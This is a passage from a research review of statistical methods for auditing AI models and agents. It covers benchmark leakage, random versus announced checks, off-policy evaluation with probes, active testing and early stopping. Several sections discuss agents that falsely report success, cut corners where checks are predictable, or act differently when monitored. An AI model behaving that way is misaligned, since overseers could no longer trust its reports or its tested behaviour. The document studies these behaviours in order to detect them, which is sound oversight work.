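The evaluator can counteract the leak by continually moving the test towards neglected tasks, which it might discover from user complaints, incident reports or reviews of coverage. Truong and colleagues suggest choosing k to minimise

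σ²/k + k/(ρF + k),

where σ² is the variance of scores across tasks and ρ is the share of the test distribution that the evaluator replaces each round. With 400 tasks, a σ of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.1, the best k is about 2. A score based on two tasks has a standard error of 21 percentage points, too large to rank most models. The formula adds a variance to a bound on lost performance as if they were equally costly, so an evaluator who needs accurate scores should give the first term more weight.

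To illustrate the theory, the researchers used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted eight underlying skills to the results and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that required none of four hidden skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the simulated developer neglected the hidden skills, no matter how many tasks the evaluator used. When the tasks were random and private, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the social optimum. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell.

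The simulation uses real data on the questions but takes the developer's behaviour from the theory's assumptions, so it doesn't show how companies would respond. The correction may also be slow. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders find it harder to scrutinise a private test.

### Independent checks on an agent's claims

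Agents can also report success on tasks they have failed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes limiting this with several independent checks, such as a test of the result, a review of the tool records and an audit by a second model. If the checks err independently, the probability that all of them miss a false claim is the product of their individual miss probabilities. Two checks that each detect 60% of false claims would then together miss 16%, but they would miss 40% if they always made the same mistakes.

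Su claims that this product is also an upper bound on the *gaming rate*, the share of claimed successes that are false. This is wrong when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds at 200 of 1,000 tasks but claims success at all of them, and the checks detect 80% of the false claims. The evaluator rejects 640 false claims and accepts the other 160 along with the 200 true ones. Of the 360 accepted claims, 44% are false, although the bound is 20%. With 80% detection and an agent that claims every task, the bound holds only if the true success rate is at least 44%. The product limits the share of false claims that pass the checks, so an evaluator also needs the success rate to know how far to trust an accepted claim.

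Penalties could improve the result by discouraging false claims. If being caught only cancels the payment, the agent loses nothing by trying. If 80% of false claims are detected, a further penalty of more than a quarter of the payment would make them unprofitable on average.

Su recommends assigning checks at random, arguing that "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent". But Su's model takes the strength of the checks as given and leaves out the agent's response to them. In Su's simulation, the full system of incentives reduced the gaming rate from 33% to 11.5%, and removing verification raised it only to 13.7%. These figures are weak evidence about real models because the simulated agent's tendency to make false claims was programmed in.

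Su also ran two real language models on 60 short tasks under four conditions, making 240 runs. In two of the conditions, the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. This had no detectable effect on verified success, and the models made almost no false claims in any condition. Since there was so little gaming, the experiment can't show whether independent checks would limit it.

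### When predictable targeting defeats itself

Predictable checks are sometimes useful. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares evaluation with traffic policing. Telling drivers where police are posted at least prevents speeding on those roads when police are few, but if police are numerous or fines are high, keeping their locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), applies this to exams and concludes that students who find learning hard should know exactly what the exam requires, since otherwise they may learn little.

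The same reasoning applies to an AI agent whose behaviour responds to penalties. Suppose the agent works in ten regions with equal traffic. It gains 1 unit per run by cutting corners but receives a penalty of 5 units if the evaluator checks that run, so it stops cutting corners once the chance of a check exceeds 20%. It fails 2% of tasks when it works carefully and 10% when it cuts corners.

| Share of runs checked | Where the checks fall | True failure rate | Failure rate among checked runs |
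|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Every run in one announced region | 9.2% | 2% |
| 10% | Random runs in all regions | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | Every run in three announced regions | 7.6% | 2% |
| 30% | Random runs in all regions | 2% | 2% |

When the evaluator can check only 10% of runs, announced checks prevent some failures and random checks prevent none. But announced checks give an estimated failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 9.2%, while random checks measure it correctly. Announced checks are therefore better for protecting one important region, and random checks are better for finding out how often the agent fails. When the evaluator can check 30% of runs, random checks are better for both purposes.

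Predictable targeting is counterproductive when the agent or its developer can tell where the checks will fall, gains by behaving differently elsewhere, and would have faced enough random checks to make that unprofitable. If the purpose is to estimate the overall failure rate, the first two conditions are enough. A rule that always sends probes to the region with the most recent failures is easy to predict, and it withdraws probes from a region as soon as the checks have improved behaviour there.

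An evaluator with more checks than it needs to deter the agent everywhere can still target the rest. In the example, deterrence requires checking slightly more than 20% of runs in every region. An evaluator who can check 30% can use the allocation formulas to target the remainder, and can publish the minimum rate as long as the choice of runs stays secret. This works best when the evaluator samples records of completed runs, because the agent has already acted by then. A probe sent to the agent in advance provides the same protection only if the agent can't recognise it as a test.

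## Simulated audits that fill gaps in operational logs

A multi-step agent reaches some situations only after particular earlier actions, so an evaluator has to plan how to get a probe there. Li and colleagues developed a method for this called CAD (Flow-Constrained Audit Design), which combines a fixed set of operational logs with a limited number of probes to estimate how well a new agent would perform.

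### What old logs reveal about a new agent

A *state* is the situation an agent faces at one step. For a customer-service agent, this could be a customer disputing a charge. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as issuing a refund or asking for a receipt. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *occupancy* of a state and action is the share of all steps at which the agent takes that action in that state. Li and colleagues give later steps less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ (slightly below 1) for each step that has passed.

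*Off-policy evaluation* means using records of one policy to estimate how another would perform. Suppose an old agent spent 95% of its steps on routine requests and 5% on disputes, because it passed most disputes to staff. The new agent will spend half its steps on each. The evaluator can score the old logs and weight each step by the new agent's share of steps of that type divided by the old agent's share. Routine steps get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.53, and dispute steps get 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. Out of 1,000 logged steps, the 50 that involve disputes then carry half of the total weight.

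If the old agent had passed on every dispute, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. As with selective labels, more logs from the same agent would not fix this.

Older methods weight whole runs instead of steps. For each action in a run, they divide the new agent's probability of taking it by the old agent's, then multiply these ratios to get the run's weight. If the new agent is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged actions, the run gets a weight of more than 3,000, and a few such runs dominate the estimate. Occupancy weights avoid this multiplication because they depend only on how often each agent reaches a state and takes an action there, but the evaluator has to estimate how often the new agent would do so.

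### How well the data match the new agent's work

Let d be the new agent's occupancy of each state and action, and q the occupancy in the logs and probes combined. CAD chooses probes to minimise

Ψ = Σ d²/q,

where Σ means the sum over all states and actions. Ψ equals 1 when the combined data match the new agent's work exactly, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero for something the agent does. It is the variance formula for a stratified estimate with the spread left out. If results are independent and outcomes have the same spread σ everywhere, the variance from N results is σ²Ψ/N.

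The last column of the table shows how many results from the new agent's own mix of work would give the same precision under that assumption.

| 1,000 results | Share from disputes | Ψ | Equivalent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | 5% | 5.26 | 190 |
| 800 logs, 200 probes that copy the new agent's mix | 14% | 2.08 | 482 |
| 800 logs, 200 probes that all go to disputes | 24% | 1.37 | 730 |

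Running the new agent itself is therefore a poor use of these probes, because half of them would repeat routine work the logs already contain. Even the best design can't reach a Ψ of 1 here, because 760 of the 800 logs are routine steps and the evaluator would need 720 dispute probes to balance them.

If evaluators could send probes anywhere, the best allocation would follow the earlier rule for counting logs, with all spreads set equal. Li and colleagues compare this allocation to Neyman allocation.

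*Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea. In its example, an agent chooses equally often between two actions, worth 2 and 4, so its true average is 3. Three logged runs give 2, 2 and 4. If the evaluator runs the agent once more, the expected average of all four runs is 2.75, but it is exactly 3 if the evaluator deliberately takes the second action instead.

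They also tested the idea with 100 runs from a slightly different, older policy. Favouring actions that were too rare in the existing data eventually gave a lower error than using only runs of the new policy, even when they counted the old runs towards the total. The advantage disappeared when outcomes were very noisy. Their method corrects the choice of action in whatever state a run has reached, but it doesn't plan a route to a rare state. Li and colleagues do not compare CAD with this method.

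### Planning a route to a rare state

A CAD probe runs software that follows a separate *probe policy*, not the agent under audit. This policy may favour actions that the agent seldom takes. The evaluator records what happens and can weight the results by using the agent's known action probabilities to estimate how the agent would have performed.

The *flow constraint* limits which occupancies a probe policy can produce. For every state,

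occupancy = (1 − γ) × (chance of starting there) + γ × (arrivals from all states).

This constraint prevents the evaluator from planning more visits to a state than the environment allows. If only half the attempts to bring about a dispute succeed and the rest remain routine requests, 200 probes aimed at disputes will produce 100 disputes and 100 routine requests. Ψ will then be 2.08, no better than if the evaluator had copied the new agent's mix. Any occupancy that satisfies the constraint corresponds to a policy, so the evaluator can first choose the visits and then work out which actions produce them.

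Li and colleagues show that when probes make up only a small share of the data, choosing a probe policy becomes a route-planning problem. Each visit earns points equal to the square of its weight, and the best policy collects the most points on average. In the example, a dispute earns 100 points and a routine step 0.28, so a long detour through routine work can be worthwhile if it ends in a dispute. This simplification applies only if the logs already contain everything the new agent does, because otherwise some weights are infinite.

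### The rounds of an audit

The evaluator doesn't know the new agent's occupancy in advance, so CAD works in rounds:

1. The evaluator counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. If the data don't include an action in some state, the evaluator assumes that every next state is equally likely.
2. The evaluator estimates the new agent's occupancy by following its action probabilities through these estimated transitions, one step at a time.
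3. The evaluator finds the probe occupancy that minimises Ψ, given the logs, the previous probes and the flow constraint. This problem is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minimum, so standard software can solve it.
4. In each state, the evaluator divides the planned visits for each action by the state's total. These shares are the probe policy.
5. The evaluator runs a batch of probes and adds the visits that actually occurred to the data.

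After the last round, the evaluator re-estimates the transitions and occupancy and computes the weighted average over logs and probes. Li and colleagues recommend three rounds. Fewer rounds give the evaluator little chance to correct a bad design, and more would make each batch too small to be informative. A budget of five probes gives batches of one, one and three.

The second step is least reliable for blind spots, where the evaluator needs it most, because the evaluator must use data that hardly include a blind spot to estimate how often the new agent enters it, and so how much it matters. In an environment with 15 states, the default in the first step gives each next state a probability of 1 in 15, which is high enough to direct some probes there. With a million states, the default would give almost no indication of where to look.

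The final formula averages only over observed steps, so a blind spot that the probes never reached contributes zero. If the score is a penalty for accidents, the estimate treats the unvisited situation as perfectly safe.

### Results in three simulators

Li and colleagues compared CAD with logs alone, with partly or wholly random probes, and with running the new agent itself. They used the same weighting method to combine all three kinds of probe with the logs.

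In *Gridworld*, the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal on a grid of 15 squares. The logs come from a policy that moves mostly at random and often to the left, so it rarely gets past the wall. The new agent heads for the goal, and its true value (its average total score after discounting) is 3.0.

In *LunarLander*, a rocket has to land gently. The old policy was trained to land the rocket. The new policy behaves the same way, except that at low altitude it fires the left engine instead of taking the chosen action 20% of the time. The new policy's true value is about 14. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so Li and colleagues grouped the states into 160 overlapping cells. They also fitted five models of the rocket's movement to the data and simulated the new policy in them to estimate its occupancy.

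The third test uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The logs come from human drivers, and the new agent is a driving policy that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. They penalised the policy for leaving the road or overlapping another object. They call this a real-world case study, but the probes ran in a driving simulator.

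The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) for some of the settings.

| Simulation | Logs | Probes | Logs alone | Random probes | New agent's own runs | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
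| Waymo | 1,000 | 10 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Across all 40 settings, CAD had a lower error than the new agent's own runs in 36, tied in two and did worse in two. The two losses were in Gridworld, with 200 logs and 100 probes, and in the Waymo test, with 500 logs and 100 probes, though the Waymo difference was within the range of chance. In Gridworld, CAD's advantage was largest when probes were few. With 100 logs, its mean squared error was about a ninth of the alternative's with 5 probes and about five-sixths with 50. The other two tests did not follow this pattern. In LunarLander, the largest advantage came with 2,000 logs and 200 probes, where CAD's mean squared error was about a ninth of the alternative's. In the Waymo test with 1,000 logs, it came with 50 probes.

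In Gridworld, estimates from logs alone were hardly better than guessing that the agent's value is zero, which would give an error of 3.0. The methods that multiply action probabilities sometimes did even worse. In the Waymo test, two of these estimators had errors above 10 in every setting, hundreds of times the error of the simpler estimate from logs alone.

Gridworld is also an easy case because each square always gives the same reward, so a single visit reveals it. Once the probes have reached the squares that matter, the remaining error comes from estimating how the agent moves.

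In LunarLander, extra logs sometimes made the estimate worse. With 100 of the new agent's own runs, the mean squared error rose from 49 to 67 to 83 as the number of logs grew from 1,000 to 2,000 to 5,000. The likely reason is that states are grouped into cells. The weights correct for how often each agent visits a cell, but the two agents may be in different positions within it and receive different rewards. Adding logs then gives the old agent's positions more influence on the estimate.

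Li and colleagues' theory includes an error of this kind that does not shrink with more data. In LunarLander, if average rewards within a cell differ by 0.1 per step, their bound allows an error of about 24 points, more than the value being estimated. The bound also assumes that the cells were fixed in advance, but in their experiments Li and colleagues built the cells from the same logs they used for the estimate.

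None of the experiments compares CAD with the simplest alternative, which is to run the new agent and average the results without using the logs. In LunarLander, a plain average of 200 runs would match CAD's error of 4.9 if single-run scores had a standard deviation of about 69 points. An average of ten runs would match CAD's error of 8.0 if the standard deviation were 25. The paper does not report the standard deviation, so CAD's advantage over a plain average is unknown.

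The discount factor affects what the Waymo results mean for safety. Each step lasts a tenth of a second and counts 10% less than the one before, so about 90% of the weight falls on the first 2.2 seconds. A collision after five seconds counts about 0.5% as much as one at the start. An evaluator who cares equally about early and late collisions would need a factor much closer to 1, and the estimate would then depend on states that are further from the start and harder to predict.

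### What the criterion and its guarantee leave out

Ψ does not depend on outcomes. Suppose a new agent divides its work equally between two regions, fails 2% of the time in one and 50% in the other, and has no logs in either. Minimising Ψ gives each region half the probes, while Neyman's rule gives the second region 78%. Splitting the probes equally makes the variance of the estimated overall failure rate about 32% higher than under Neyman's rule.

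One advantage of ignoring outcomes is that a region keeps its share of probes under CAD even if it happens to show no failures in a small pilot, whereas it can lose all its later probes under Neyman's rule.

Other methods do use outcomes. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) showed that running a different policy can give a more accurate estimate than running the target policy. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the best rule for a single decision, which is to sample each action in proportion to how often the agent takes it multiplied by the size of its outcome. If an agent takes an action 1% of the time and that action has an outcome 99 times as large as the usual one, it should make up half of the probes. CAD without logs would give it 1%.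 The evaluator has to know the sizes of the outcomes roughly in advance, and Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate them from old logs.

*ReVar* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2022) allocates samples according to the spread of outcomes, including the spread at later steps. In one example, an agent chooses equally often between two actions whose immediate outcomes have variances of 400 and 600. Based on those variances alone, the second action should get 55% of the samples. But the first action leads to a state where outcomes have a variance of 400, and the second to a state where the variance is only 4, so the first should get about 53%. The proof covers only environments in which each state can be reached by just one path.

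CAD's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. For a probe policy fixed in advance, Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most a constant times Ψ/n, where n is the number of runs, provided that the estimated occupancies are accurate enough. CAD changes its policy between rounds, so it needs a second bound, which includes a term proportional to 1/(n²λ²). Here λ is a small number that the evaluator adds to q so that no weight becomes infinite.

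Li and colleagues recommend a λ of about 10⁻⁶. At that value, this term alone makes the bound more than a billion times the largest possible squared score, even in the largest Gridworld audit, which has 700 runs. The bound would be informative there only if λ were at least 0.06, which would shrink the weight of an average state and action to about a fifth of its proper size. The evidence that CAD works at the recommended setting therefore comes from the experiments.

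### Applying the method to language-model agents

Li and colleagues mention agents built on large language models as a reason for their work but tested none. Such an agent acts by writing text and can phrase the same command in many ways, so the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every phrasing. Many developers do not reveal these probabilities. An evaluator could instead estimate how likely each action is by presenting the agent with the same state repeatedly and recording its choices without carrying them out. That works for common actions, but 100 trials would miss an action with a probability of 1% about 37% of the time.

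These trials would also show only how the agent behaves in a test. If it responds to monitoring and acts differently in deployment, CAD will estimate the performance of the wrong policy. More probes would not reveal the mistake, because they show the results of each action, not which actions the agent chooses.

A state is harder still to define. CAD assumes that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. For a language-model agent, the state may therefore have to include the whole transcript so far, and two long transcripts are almost never identical. The evaluator would have to group them, and as in LunarLander, runs in the same group might differ in ways that matter.

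Weighting whole runs avoids the grouping but fails because the weights vary too widely. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that shop, answer questions, and do household and science tasks in simulated environments. The weights, which are the ratios of a run's probability under the new agent to its probability under the old one, spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. When they used these weights to rank versions of an agent, the average rank correlation with true performance was −0.61, where 1 means the right order and −1 the reverse.

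They had more success by training a model of the environment on the logs and letting the new agent act inside it, which raised the average correlation to 0.82. But five of their six comparisons involved only five versions of an agent, which differed in how often a random action replaced the agent's own choice. They also tested only the ranking, so an auditor can't conclude that the estimated performance was accurate.

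*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) does not use probabilities. It starts with human scores for an old model's answers, collects unscored answers from the new model, and has an automated judge score both sets. It then corrects the judge's average score for the new model using the judge's errors on the old one, giving more weight to old answers that are close in meaning to the new ones. This requires only the text of the answers, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues warn that software that measures similarity of meaning can rate two texts as almost the same when they differ only by a "not", even though the texts can lead to entirely different results.

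## Benchmark experiments on estimating average performance

An allocation rule is hard to test on a deployed model because nobody knows the model's true failure rate. Most researchers instead use a benchmark on which every answer has already been scored. They hide the scores, use the rule to choose which ones to reveal, estimate the average from those, and compare it with the average of the whole benchmark. Because this requires no new scoring, they can repeat the experiment thousands of times and measure the typical error. They usually compare the rule with random sampling of the same number of scores. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to rank game-playing agents, but most of this work concerns the average score of a single model.

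### Labelling the answers most likely to be wrong

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) started this line of work. It covers cases where the model's answers are easy to obtain but the correct answers are hard to find, perhaps taking weeks in a laboratory. The evaluator has a pool of N inputs and can label only M of them. A surrogate predicts the correct label for every input. The evaluator uses these predictions to calculate each input's expected *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, and draws the next input with probability proportional to that loss. The evaluator can then retrain the surrogate on the new label and repeat the process.

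Likely mistakes enter this sample too often, so its raw average overstates the loss. To correct this, the evaluator multiplies the loss of the m-th labelled input by

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the evaluator drew that input. When M is small, v is close to 1/(Nq), the usual inverse-probability weight. The rest of the formula allows for the fact that the evaluator never labels the same input twice. If every remaining input is equally likely, or if the evaluator labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1.

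This method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same accuracy on two easier image benchmarks, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. For one network trained on only 250 images, using the network's own uncertainty to choose labels did worse than random sampling. The largest losses come from a model's confident mistakes, which its own uncertainty does not reveal. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a simpler kind of model, which was not much more accurate than the network but made different mistakes.

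Most of these experiments measured a loss that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. The gain over random sampling can disappear when the evaluator estimates a failure rate, where each answer scores 0 or 1. Suppose 100 answers in a pool of 1,000 each have a 30% chance of being wrong, and the other 900 each have a 2% chance. Sampling in proportion to expected loss assigns 62.5% of the labels to the 100 doubtful answers. With 50 labels, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 3.0 percentage points, the same as with random sampling. The evaluator finds more failures, but each failure found among the other 900 answers has a weight of 2.4 in the estimate. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the chance of failure would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

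The two errors are equal only if the surrogate's probabilities are exactly right and the labelled items are a small part of the pool. Kossen and colleagues needed fewer labels to estimate the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with this method, so it can still help when scores are 0 or 1.

### Predicting the scores that stay hidden

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, went further and used the surrogate for the estimate itself. They averaged its predicted losses over the whole pool and used the labels only to improve the surrogate. The evaluator can therefore always label the input that seems most useful instead of drawing inputs at random. Their selection rule, XWED, favours inputs where a label would be most informative for the surrogate and the potential loss is large.

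This avoids a weakness of the earlier method, in which a poor initial surrogate can give some labels very large weights that stay in the estimate. In tests on image classifiers, the new estimates were consistently more accurate. However, nothing corrects the surrogate's mistakes, so they can bias the estimate, whereas with weighting a poor surrogate only increases the estimate's variance.

Retraining a surrogate after every label is too expensive when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, avoided this by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then leaving it unchanged. Because such a crude surrogate makes many mistakes, they returned to weighting. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter surrogate could guide the evaluation of a model ten times its size. An evaluator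 can also choose inputs using only the surrogate's uncertainty, then run the large model only on those. This helps most when running the model costs more than scoring its answers, as with long agent tasks.

On four text-classification benchmarks, with up to 400 labels, the method reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match this, and the saving was smaller than on the image benchmarks. In one case the method did worse than random sampling, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in a film-review dataset. The method seldom selects inputs on which the surrogate and the model confidently agree, and it gives a large weight to those it does select. If such an input has a wrong label, the model's loss looks large when it isn't, and the weight multiplies that error.

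In practice an evaluator runs such a procedure once and can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. The researchers therefore estimated the error by resampling the weighted losses from a single run. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so the intervals are useful but somewhat too narrow.

### Learning from the results of earlier models

A company that tests many versions of a model can use old results to predict new ones. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this with a method called Factorized Active Querying. The method uses earlier models' results to fit a short list of numbers to each question, describing the abilities it requires, and a corresponding list to each model, describing its strengths. The better the two lists match, the higher the predicted probability p̂ that the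 model answers the question correctly.

For a new model, each question asked gives one estimate of the overall accuracy:

(average of p̂ over all N questions) + (z − p̂)/(Nq),

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the probability of selecting that question. The final result is the average of these estimates. The second term removes the bias from poor predictions, so bad predictions make the result less precise but not systematically wrong.

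Subtracting the prediction also changes which questions are worth asking. An input that the model is certain to get wrong has high priority in Active Testing but none here, because its predicted result is already in the average. As in Neyman's rule, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of a correct answer. Early in the test, the evaluator gives more weight to questions that quickly reveal the new model's strengths. The evaluator also chooses a share of the questions at random, 5% in the recommended setting.

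The researchers collected the results of about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard and sorted the models by release date. They used the older half as history and the newer half, about 2,200 models, as the test. On the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, with complete histories, 1,500 selected questions gave an interval as narrow as 7,515 random ones. Across two sets of benchmarks and all budgets, the *effective sample size*, meaning the number of random questions that would give the same precision, was four to five times the number of questions asked. It was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best competing method, even though the researchers chose each competing method's settings with hindsight. Some of those methods already used Neyman's rule with each question's past difficulty.

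The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, with a shortfall of less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. Coverage was stable for newer models and across levels of accuracy. However, the mathematical guarantee is approximate and holds only for large samples. With 1,200 questions, one standard way to get an exact guarantee gives an interval of plus or minus 157 percentage points, which is useless for a figure between 0 and 100. The evidence that the intervals work at ordinary budgets therefore comes from the experiments.

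The method's gain depends on the old results it can use. With only 0.1% of them available, its advantage over the best competitors was small, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. In a "cold start" test on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers used no old GPQA results. They inferred each question's requirements from similarly worded MMLU-Pro questions, and the effective sample size was at most 1.32 times the number of questions asked. With no useful prior information, the method can't be expected to beat random sampling. Many public models are adapted from the same base models, which may make old results unusually good predictors. An evaluator testing a behaviour that has barely been monitored has few old results to use, so their situation is much closer to the cold start.

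### Dividing repeated runs among tasks

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an evaluator also has to decide how often to repeat each one. Kher and colleagues used a greedy rule to count the prompts that a model handles reliably. The rule sends each new run to the prompt where it should most reduce the uncertainty about that count. They compared it with round-robin allocation, which runs every prompt equally often. Greedy allocation saved runs on two agent benchmarks, and it saved more than half the runs when they compared two chat models on MT-Bench.

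The greedy rule did slightly better than Thompson sampling, although the plug-in rule that Morikawa and colleagues tested had failed badly. Unlike the plug-in rule, the greedy rule starts from a prior for each prompt's pass rate, which prevents false zeros. In these tests, the greedy rule tried every prompt before its average reached two to four runs per prompt.

The saving also depends on the refusal-rate threshold. Greedy allocation did not save runs on a benchmark of harmful requests when the researchers asked which requests the model refuses more than 95% of the time, because confirming such a high rate takes many runs for nearly every request. With a threshold of 80% or lower, a few runs settled most requests, and greedy allocation saved 54% to 84% of the runs by concentrating on the uncertain requests. However, the two agent benchmarks contained only 15 and 27 tasks, and the researchers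 used their own estimate from all the runs they had collected as the true answer in these tests.

Shen and colleagues collected far more answers, 8.7 million in total, by running six models 1,024 times on each of 1,418 problems. Their method, which pools the pilot results across tasks, reduced the variance by 13% on average with a budget of 8 runs per task and by 34% with 64. In the only case where it did worse than equal repetition, the variance rose by at most 2.4%.

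Targeting runs to reduce variance doesn't always save time, because the evaluator can't settle the final allocation until the slowest pilot run has finished. In the experiments, runs that seemed likely to be needed were started during this wait, and those that proved unnecessary were discarded. The targeted method was then compared with equal repetition that used enough extra runs to reach about the same variance. With a budget of 8 runs per task, the targeted method took 11% longer than the original equal division, while equal repetition with extra runs took only 4% longer. With 64 runs per task, the targeted method took 7% longer and equal repetition with extra runs took 43% longer. Targeting therefore saved time only with larger budgets. These timings exclude the time needed to score the answers.

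### Stopping before the planned end

An evaluator can also save money by cancelling runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released a tool for this, optstop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes two stopping rules. The precision rule ends testing when the 97% credible interval, a range that contains the rate with an estimated probability of 97%, is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. The stabilisation rule ends testing when further runs have almost stopped narrowing the interval. The tool applies these rules to single test items and to whole groups, such as one model on one task. If neither rule ends the test early, it runs to its planned end.

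The stabilisation rule can end a test while the estimate is still imprecise, because an interval always narrows more slowly as runs accumulate.

Pilditch tried the optstop software on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 2,000 planned runs. The tests ran to the end while the software recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results of the shortened and full tests differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the saving is smaller when fewer runs are planned. It recommends checking optstop on finished tests before using it to stop live ones.

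Early stopping is most dangerous for rare behaviour because a run of identical results quickly produces a narrow interval. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can ever carry out a dangerous task. If every success rate is assumed equally likely at the start, about 80 failures in a row are enough to make a 97% interval narrower than 5 percentage points. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 80 times in a row about 45% of the time. The evaluator would then stop with an accurate estimate of a rate near zero, but would miss that the model can succeed.

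As a safeguard, if the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the precision rule and makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter. In the simple calculation, the evaluator would then need about 420 failures in a row. A model with a 1% success rate would produce that many only 1.5% of the time, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would do so 66% of the time. None of the nine main tests triggered the safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

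The safeguard works only when the measured rate is low. If an agent completes 99% of its tasks and deletes a customer's files in the other 1%, scoring each completed task as 1 gives a rate far above the threshold, so testing can stop early. An evaluator looking for rare failures should instead score each failure as 1 so that the safeguard applies.

### What the pool leaves out

All these methods estimate the average of a fixed pool, so they can't reveal a use of the model that the pool doesn't contain. In the invented deployment at the start, suppose the benchmark represents both kinds of chat and tool use perfectly but contains no long unattended runs. The model's average failure rate on the benchmark is 2.0%, while its true rate in deployment is 3.8%. A method that needs a fifth as many probes will reach the 2.0% estimate sooner, but it won't correct the error caused by the missing runs.

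Targeted sampling can miss a small group of questions even when they are in the pool. Suppose 240 of 12,000 questions belong to a type that earlier models always answered correctly and the new model always gets wrong. If the targeting rule almost never selects them, they can be reached almost only through the 5% of probes chosen at random. With 1,200 probes, that is 60 questions, which can easily include none of this type. The estimated accuracy is then about 2 points too high. If the random probes include one such question, that single answer can move the estimate by 1.7 points.

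Even an exact average can hide large differences between prompts. In the MT-Bench comparison by Kher and colleagues, each model won about half the time, so judging by the average would suggest a tie. But one model won more than 75% of the time on 23 of the 80 prompts, and the other did so on about 20 different ones. On the benchmark of harmful requests, the model refused most requests nearly every time, but the researchers estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. A more precise average refusal rate would not reveal that such a request gets a harmful answer on almost every attempt.

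## Experiments that search for failures and changes

Evaluators have to search for failures that don't show up in an average, and they use each result to choose the next probe. Suppose an evaluator of the invented deployment tries 20 varied tasks, sees one long run fail, and then tries 30 variants of that run, 20 of which fail. The raw failure rate is 21 out of 50, or 42%, although the model fails on only 3.8% of all tasks.

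Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this figure, because nobody knows how likely the evaluator was to think of a particular variant. The sample size also depends on the results, because people tend to stop once they have found something. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an evaluator who recalculates an ordinary significance test after every probe is certain to report a problem eventually, even if none exists.

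A search can establish that a failing region exists. Zhou and colleagues developed a test for this that remains valid regardless of how the evaluator chooses regions or when they stop.

### Betting against the model

In their framework, a *failure mode* is a region that accounts for at least a set share of use, such as 5%, and in which the model's success rate is below a threshold. The *model's null hypothesis* is the claim that no such region exists. To reject it, the evaluator uses *testing by betting*. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1, chooses a suspicious region before each probe, and bets that its success rate is some figure below the threshold. After the probe, the stake is multiplied by

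(probability of the result if the bet is right) ÷ (probability of the result at the threshold).

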